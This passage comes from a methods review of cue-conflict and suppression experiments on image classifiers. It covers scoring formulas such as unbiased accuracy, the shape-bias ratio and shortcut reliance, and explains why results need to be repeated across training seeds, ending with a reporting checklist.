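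White contours on black also leave out the shading that reveals an object's depth. To test how much this matters, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, gave computer models of objects the wrong textures and made 120,000 images of them from many viewpoints, with and without shading and shadows. People were much better than every network at naming the object by its shape, and the gap was larger when only the outer contour defined the shape. Silhouettes will therefore show a greater difference between people and networks than images with shading.

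Shading helped people mainly with unusual views of an object, but it helped networks most with usual views. Baker and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. This difference fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the networks may have seen few unusual views in training. The result comes from a conference poster and needs confirmation in a full paper.

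### Preference and dependence

Conflict tests are still needed despite the faults of the style-transfer images, because removing a cue measures something different. A conflict test measures *preference*, which is which cue determines the network's answer when the cues disagree, while a suppression test measures *dependence*, which is how much worse the network does without a cue.

The three-to-one network shows how much the results of suppression and swapping can differ. If blanks are neutral, it scores 100% with either the digit or the photograph blanked, so it depends on neither cue. When the cues disagree, it always follows the digit. Suppression alone would suggest that the digit has no special role, and swapping alone would suggest that the network ignores the photograph. Such redundancy is a particular risk with perfectly confounded cues, because either one is enough to classify every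 training image.

A network can also depend heavily on a cue it does not prefer. For example, it may need local shape to recognise ordinary photographs but follow texture in a conflict image where texture fills the whole background. Neither result predicts the other, so a claim about which cue a network "uses" should specify the test.

Suppression also shares the main weakness of conflict images, which is that the alteration can affect the network by itself. Shuffling the pieces of a photograph creates a grid of false edges. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* measured the effect of this grid by copying only the lines between the shuffled pieces onto the intact photograph. The table gives the share of accuracy that remained with an 8 by 8 grid.

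| Network | Grid lines only | Pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

The grid lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by almost half, even though every part of the object was still in place. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, they account for about two-thirds of the total drop in accuracy. The lines interrupt some real edges, so their effect is not entirely an artefact, and shuffling always reduced accuracy further. The main experiment on local shape also used a coarser 6 by 6 grid, which has fewer lines. But part of the apparent reliance on local shape is probably a reaction to an unfamiliar grid.

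Controlled-training experiments avoid several of the problems in the ImageNet dispute. Experimenters can recolour a drawn shape without style transfer, or swap intact halves between joined pictures. The network's classes are exactly those the cues indicate, so nobody has to map 1,000 classes onto 16. The cues still need to be legible and balanced. For example, if a texture filled only the object during training, filling the background with it during the test would give texture an advantage it did not have in training.

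### Checking the altered images

A few extra test sets can show whether the network is responding to the conflict or to the editing. None of them requires changing the network.

1. **Replace a cue with another example from the same class.** Put a different digit 1 above each truck, using the same program that makes the conflict images. The cues still agree, so any fall in accuracy comes from the editing. The 80 style-transfer images with the same category for shape and texture could serve this purpose. Geirhos and colleagues left them out of the comparison because they contain no conflict, but a network that often fails on a cat with cat fur is having trouble with style transfer itself.
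2. **Check that each cue is legible in the finished image.** Train a second network on photographs with random digits, then give it the conflict images. If it cannot classify them by the photograph, the main network's failure to do so is not evidence of a preference for the digit.
3. **Remove a cue in more than one way.** Try black, mid-grey, random noise and the average of all training digits. A result that appears with only one filling probably reflects how the network reads that filling.
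4. **Give similarity tests to an untrained network.** A preference that exists before training, as in the experiment with faded backgrounds, may come from overlapping pixels.
5. **Keep the file handling the same.** Resize, compress and normalise the test images exactly as in training. If only the conflict images pass through an extra round of compression, for instance, they differ from the training images in more than the combination of cues.

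## Scoring the answers and repeating the run across seeds

A conflict test produces one answer per image, and the experimenter has to reduce thousands of answers to a few numbers. Researchers use several formulas for this, and two of them can lead to very different conclusions about the same network. The experimenter also has to train more than one network, because a single network's score describes only one possible outcome of the training procedure.

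### Unbiased accuracy on the grid

Scimeca and colleagues score a network once for each cue. They test it on images from every cell of the grid, including the diagonal, and count an answer as correct if it matches the class that the cue indicates. The *unbiased accuracy* for cue k is the average over all cells:

Aₖ = (1 / Lᴷ) · Σ Pr[answer = class indicated by cue k]

Here L is the number of classes, K is the number of cues, and the sum covers all Lᴷ cells. The published formula has k instead of K in the exponent, which must be a misprint because the divisor would then change from cue to cue. With two cues and equally common classes, the unbiased accuracy for the photograph in a joined image equals the accuracy with randomised digits.

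The table applies the formula to five possible networks on the grid of three colours and three shapes.

| Network | Diagonal accuracy | Colour score | Shape score | Off-diagonal answers that match neither cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers by colour | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | none |
| Follows colour in three off-diagonal cells and shape in the other three | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | none |
| Uses colour for blue objects and shape for the rest | 1 | 5/9 | 7/9 | none |
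| Names the third class in every off-diagonal cell | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | all |
| Guesses on every image | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | one third |

The pure colour network scores 1/3 for shape because the three diagonal cells count for both cues. Any network that has learned the diagonal scores at least 1/3, so this score is not evidence that the network uses shape even slightly.

Scimeca and colleagues prove that a network scores 1 for a cue only if it always answers by that cue, and that it then scores 1/L for every other cue. But a score of 1/L for shape does not mean that the network uses colour. A network that names the third class for a blue triangle scores 1/3 for both cues, and so does one that guesses. Diagonal accuracy distinguishes these two networks, so experimenters should always report it with the cue scores.

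With two cues, the experimenter can also remove the diagonal from the score. If D is the diagonal accuracy, the share of off-diagonal answers that match a cue is

q = (L · A − D) / (L − 1)

For the network that splits the off-diagonal cells evenly, this gives (3 × 2/3 − 1) / 2 = 1/2 for each cue. For the network that names the third class, it gives zero for both. The third network in the table switches rules when the object is blue. Its scores of 1/3 for colour and 2/3 for shape look like a general lean towards shape, and you can see the switch only in the answers for each cell.

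More cues make a single answer harder to interpret. The DSprites grid has four cues but only three classes, so at least two cues point to the same class in each of the 81 cells. An experimenter can compare colour with shape using the 54 cells in which those two disagree. Size and orientation vary evenly across these cells, so a network that used only size would match colour in a third of them, shape in a third and neither in a third.

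### The shape-bias ratio

For their style-transfer images, Geirhos and colleagues used a score that leaves out every answer matching neither cue:

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Here nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. The ratio is 1 for a network that uses only shape and 0 for one that uses only texture. It is undefined for a network that always names the third class, and if a network names the third class on all but a few images, the ratio is based only on those few.

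*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* points out that a network that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same ratio, 0.8, as one that matches them in 80% and 20%, even though the first network gives an unrelated answer for 90% of images. The ratio can also rise while the network matches the shape less often. If training changes the shares from 20% and 20% to 15% and 5%, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

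Two results in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* come close to this in practice. The CIFAR-10 networks first trained with uninformative textures followed the object on 30.5% of conflict images and the texture on 6.8%, a ratio of 0.82. A small vision transformer first trained on images that emphasised the structure of four drawn shapes followed shape on 64.3% and texture on 12.8%, a ratio of 0.83. But 63% of the CIFAR-10 answers matched neither cue, compared with 23% for the drawn shapes.

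These percentages depend on the number of classes. With L classes, a blind guess on a conflict image with two cues matches one of them with probability 2/L, which is 20% for ten classes, 50% for four and 67% for three. The CIFAR-10 networks matched one of the cues on about 37% of images, so they did better than the 20% expected from guessing, though the ratio of the two figures overstates the difference.

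With two classes the probability is 100%, because every answer matches one cue or the other. A network that answers "class 1" whenever an image looks unusual will match colour on one kind of conflict image and shape on the other. It scores 3/4 for each cue, the same as a network that uses both cues equally. The experimenter can distinguish the two networks by scoring each kind of conflict image separately or by using more classes. MNIST-CIFAR with all ten classes, for instance, allows answers that match neither the digit nor the photograph.

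Geirhos and colleagues avoided part of the problem by also plotting the share of all trials in which the answer matched either cue, which the ratio alone does not show. Limiting the labels creates a similar problem in ready-made networks, because a network whose first answer is "rabbit" and second is "cat" counts as having recognised a cat if "rabbit" is not on the list.

Combining several measures into one score can count the same failure more than once. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* also gives a "shortcut score", which adds three quantities measured on conflict images: the error rate against the object label, the share of answers that match the texture, and the calibration error (the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy). When the texture predicted every label in the digit experiment, the first two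 terms were 0.995 and 0.975 and the total was 2.930, so the calibration error must have been 0.96. A classifier that confidently follows the texture will score badly on all three terms, so the total adds little information beyond the texture share. The paper treats the score as secondary for this reason.

### Reliance compared with an ideal classifier

To compare a network with the best possible classifier for the same data, Hermann and colleagues test both on 900 artificial examples, called probes, which cover every combination of 30 values of the shortcut feature and 30 values of the core feature. Their formula is

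reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷᵢ · sign(sᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ · sign(cᵢ)| )

Here n is the number of probes, ŷᵢ is the network's answer to probe i, and sᵢ and cᵢ are the probe's shortcut and core values. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus the ideal classifier's.

Hermann and colleagues give a range of −1 to 1 for reliance, which is correct if ŷᵢ is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. If the answers are coded as 1 and −1, the range is twice as wide, so anyone who reimplements the measure should check the coding.

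If a network answers correctly on every probe whose features agree and follows the shortcut on a share q of the conflict probes, its reliance is 2q − 1. Reliance is then 1 for a network that always follows the shortcut, −1 for one that always follows the core feature, and 0 for one that divides the conflict probes equally. A network that guesses on every probe also gets about 0, so reliance has the same limitation as unbiased accuracy and needs to be reported with accuracy on the agreeing probes.

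Because shortcut bias subtracts the ideal classifier's reliance, it can be positive even when a network does not prefer the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the core feature 0.9, and the two have the correlation of 0.6 that Hermann and colleagues used. The ideal classifier then follows the shortcut on only about 16% of the conflict probes, which gives it a reliance of roughly −0.69. A network that follows each feature on half of the conflict probes therefore has a shortcut bias of 0.69. In this setting, the bias of 0.53 that Hermann and colleagues report for one of their networks would mean that the network followed the core feature on about 58% of conflict probes. A network that relied entirely on the shortcut would have a bias of 1.69, outside the range of −1 to 1 that they give for bias.

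The measure helps decide whether a network relies on a cue more than the evidence justifies. The cues in a perfectly confounded training set never disagree, so the set doesn't show how much reliance on each cue is justified. If the cues are otherwise symmetrical, the natural baseline is an even split, and the bias is the same as the reliance. If they are not, an ideal learner may still favour one. In one experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, the ideal learner favoured the single patch over the shape.

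### Why decodability is not use

All of these scores depend on the network's answers. A decoder measures something else, because it learns its own weights and can use activations that the network ignores.

Suppose the last hidden layer has two activations. The first is positive for class 1 colours and negative for class 2 colours, and the second does the same for shapes. The output layer gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, so the network always answers by colour. A decoder trained to name the shape will put all its weight on the second activation and score 100%, even though setting that activation to zero would not change any of the network's answers.

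Poor decodability is better evidence. If a network always answers by colour, its output layer already decodes colour from the last hidden layer. A decoder of the same form, properly trained on that hidden layer, should therefore succeed too. If it fails, the network's answers cannot be tracking colour closely. This argument works only for the last hidden layer, since later layers can extract information that a simple decoder misses in an earlier one.

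Hermann and Lampinen found that, in their lists of binary values, decoders could read the easy feature fairly accurately even when it did not predict the label at all and the network was relying on the hard one, but could read the hard feature only when the network was using it.

A network's use of a feature can also change during training. In one set of runs, the easy feature was 65% predictive and the hard one 90%. Before training, decoders could already read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The networks learned to use the easy feature first, and its decoding accuracy rose sharply. As they learned the hard feature, they used the easy one less and its decoding accuracy fell, though never to chance. Testing these networks only early in training would therefore have identified the wrong feature.

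### What an average can hide

If ten networks with different seeds follow colour on 50% of conflict images on average, each may follow colour on about half of the images, or five may always follow colour and five always shape. In the second case the average describes none of the networks, much as the average in Malhotra and colleagues' study described hardly any of the participants. The standard deviation across runs is close to zero in the first case and about 50 percentage points in the second. A plot with one dot for each run is easier to read and also shows patterns less regular than these two.

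Researchers have found such splits in several kinds of task. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) tests whether vision models can judge if objects are the same or different in kinds of image they were not trained on. The main results are medians over five seeds, which do not show how badly the worst two runs did. In the two settings with the best results, some seeds did well on all three test sets, but one seed in one setting and two in the other did much worse on all of them. All the runs in a setting began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples.

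Averages over a few seeds can also make a gradual change look sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an addition task on which some runs succeed and others fail at the same model size. The probability of success rises gradually with size, but the most common result jumps, and a single run or an average of a few is likely to be close to the most common result. Similarly, if an experimenter makes a colour cue more vivid in steps and trains one network at each step, the networks might appear to switch abruptly from shape to colour even though the share of seeds that adopt colour rises gradually.

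The paper treats the runs as a mixture of two groups and measures each separately. For confounded cues, the experimenter would report how many runs adopt colour and how consistently those runs follow it. The experimenter has to choose a threshold for adopting a cue before looking at the results, such as following it in 90% of conflict answers, and also count the runs that reach the threshold for neither cue.

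Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found outliers, agents whose behaviour in new situations was unusual because of the training seed alone. If one run in twenty is unusual, ten runs have only a 40% chance of including one, while 100 runs have a 99% chance. Detecting rare outcomes therefore takes many more runs than identifying the most common one.

### How many runs are enough

Complete agreement among a few runs is weaker evidence than it looks. If a share d of all possible runs would adopt something other than colour, the chance that n independent runs all adopt colour is (1 − d)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the value of d at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

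d = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Runs, all of which adopt colour | Share of possible runs that could still differ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 100 | 3.6% |

Ten out of ten is good evidence that colour is the usual outcome, but nearly a third of runs could still turn out differently. Getting that figure below 5% takes 72 unanimous runs. The uncertainty is greater when runs disagree. For example, if five runs out of ten adopt colour, the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

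Adding test images does not narrow these intervals. A network that follows colour on 9,900 of 10,000 conflict images is almost certainly biased towards colour, but it is only one observation of what the training procedure produces.

The choice of resampling unit also matters when an experiment covers several models. In its CIFAR-10 tests with frozen encoders, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* estimates how fast the use of texture rises as texture becomes more predictive. The slope is 0.374, with a 95% interval of 0.292 to 0.461. Results from the same model tend to be alike, so the experimenters also resampled whole models, which widened the interval to 0.231–0.521. Both intervals are above zero, but the first is only a little over half as wide as the second.

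The runs must vary every factor the claim generalises over. If only the initial weights vary, the interval applies to other initial weights, but not to other samples of images or other pairings of colours with shapes. Hermann and colleagues drew a new seed for every run of their main experiment. They also compared each network with its own ideal classifier before averaging the ten biases, which keeps differences between runs from distorting the comparison. The average alone doesn't show how the biases were distributed.

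### Ten runs, basins and paths

Scimeca and colleagues plotted the mean and standard deviation of the ten runs for each kind of network, not the individual results. On DSprites, these are nearly enough to show whether every run followed colour. If nine runs had followed colour completely and one had followed shape, the mean unbiased accuracy for colour would have been 93%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The actual means were close to 100% and the spread was small, so it is very unlikely that any run ignored colour. On the faces, the plain feed-forward network varied a little more, but the order of the cues stayed the same.

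When all ten runs of one kind of network agree, as many as about 31% of runs could still differ, by the interval above. Pooling the three kinds gives 30 runs and would lower that limit to 12%, but only if the kinds were interchangeable. It is fairer to treat them as three replications with the same result.

To see why networks so regularly rely on colour, Scimeca and colleagues examined the weights of networks that used other cues. Training on the diagonal rarely produces such networks, so they trained ResNet20 on the whole grid with labels based on, for example, shape. When they shifted the weights to test the basins of attraction, these networks gradually became colour classifiers as the shifts grew, while networks that already classified by colour continued to do so even after large shifts.

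They also looked for *zero-loss paths* between a network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by orientation. A path is a curve through the space of possible weights. They adjusted the curve until every network along it classified the diagonal images almost perfectly, then measured which cue each one used. The preference has to change somewhere along the curve because the networks at its two ends use different cues.

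The preferred cue usually changed only once along a path. Most networks relied heavily on one cue or the other, and only a short stretch was mixed. On the path from colour to orientation, colour dominated until close to the orientation end. On the faces, networks relied on ethnicity for a longer stretch than on gender. If mixed networks are also rare elsewhere in the space of weights, an average of 50% across seeds is more likely to come from two groups of runs that rely on different cues than from ten mixed networks. This is only suggestive, because a path is a single curve that the experimenters constructed, and training does not follow it. Lengths along the path are also a poor guide to how much of the whole space each cue occupies.

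Shape had a larger basin than size, although ResNet20 relied on it less, possibly because the basin test does not compare the two directly. When a shape classifier stops favouring shape, it shifts towards relying on colour, so the test measures how stable reliance on shape is relative to colour. The networks also still relied on size over shape when colour no longer predicted the class, which makes the ranking from their answers more trustworthy than the ranking from basin size. Basin size describes how stable a rule is once a network has it, and a stable rule can still be hard to reach from random weights.

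The face data show a similar mismatch. The networks preferred gender to age, and gender had the larger basin. But the training error tended to rise more steeply around gender classifiers than around age classifiers, although Scimeca and colleagues generally associate preferred cues with flatter surroundings. These measurements help explain why the networks prefer colour to orientation, but they are too coarse to predict the order of two cues that rank close together.

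### Similarity between runs

Hermann and Lampinen compared runs by their internal activations instead of their answers. Their method, representational similarity analysis, has three steps:

1. Show a network a fixed set of images and record the activations of one layer.
2. For every pair of images, calculate how different the two sets of activations are, and put the results in a matrix.
3. Do the same for a second network, then calculate the correlation between the two matrices.

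A value of 1 means that images far apart in one network are also far apart in the other. The average was 0.624 for networks trained to name the shape in Trifeature images and 0.408 for networks trained on the harder task of naming the texture. Two untrained networks scored 0.619. Each condition had five runs.

These networks learned from images with uncorrelated features, so each had only one useful cue. The texture networks all learned the same task, so their low similarity means only that they represented the images in more varied ways. A low similarity score between two runs is therefore poor evidence that they used different cues.

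Hermann and Lampinen give a small example of how this can happen. A network with two hidden units can compute XOR with one unit that detects when both inputs are on and another that detects when at least one is, or with one unit for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true. The two networks give identical answers to all four inputs, but the correlation between their matrices is negative, about −0.8 with Euclidean distances.

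High similarity scores can also mislead. A network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature had activations much like those of a network trained only on the easy one, so an experimenter relying on the score could have concluded that the first network had not learned the hard feature.

Hermann and Lampinen also report that they fixed the initial weights across their vision experiments. This makes tasks easier to compare, because differences between them cannot come from different initial weights. But it also means that the order of colour, shape and texture in Trifeature has been tested less across initial weights than the order of the cues in WCST-ML. Two architectures gave the same order, which is some reassurance, but repeating the runs with new initial weights would be a better test.

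### Counting seeds after matching the cues

Most of these experiments pit an easy cue against a harder one, so agreement across seeds is expected. The seed should matter most when the cues are equally hard. The work published in 2025 and 2026 still seems to lack an experiment that first matches two perfectly confounded image cues for difficulty, then counts how many seeds produce a model that relies on each.

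The closest recent result uses sequences instead of images. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trains many Transformers on sequences that fit two rules, EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, and tests them on sequences where the rules disagree. For example, the string ")(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. Models could settle on the EQUAL-COUNT rule, but only three followed the NESTED rule completely. Deeper models varied more, both during training and at the end.

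The models that settled on NESTED often did so long after they had mastered the training task. The two rules were not matched for difficulty, and NESTED seems to be the harder one. But the delay still matters for image experiments, because many experimenters stop training once accuracy is high or keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. When cues are perfectly confounded, validation images from the diagonal cannot show whether a network is still changing from one rule to another. Testing on conflict images at several points during training would show this.

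Estimating how often training produces a model that uses one of two matched cues over the other would also take many runs. If 15 of 30 models classify by colour, the 95% interval is 31% to 69%, which can't rule out a two-to-one preference for either cue. With 50 of 100, the interval narrows to 40% to 60%.

### What to include when publishing the results

A reader needs the following to check a claim about which cue a network adopted:

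- **Answers by cell.** Give the number of answers for each class in every cell of the grid, with accuracy on new diagonal images alongside.
- **Answers that match no cue.** State their share and the number of classes, and place both next to any ratio. With two classes, note that such answers could not occur.
- **The exact formula.** State whether the diagonal cells count, how the answers are coded, and which ideal classifier or chance level serves as the baseline.
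- **Every run.** Plot or list the runs individually, and give the threshold for assigning a run to a cue. Include runs that failed to learn the diagonal, or explain why they are missing.
- **What varied between runs.** List the initial weights, the order of the data, the sample of images and the pairing of feature values, and mark which of them stayed fixed.
- **An interval based on runs.** Use the number of trained networks as the sample size, and keep different architectures separate.
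- **The time of testing.** Give the number of passes through the data, the rule for choosing the final version of the network, and any change in its answers to conflict images during training.
- **The difficulty of each cue.** Report how quickly and how accurately the same network learns each cue when the other is random.
- **Decoder results under their own heading.** Name the layer and the images used to train the decoder, and give the score for an untrained network.
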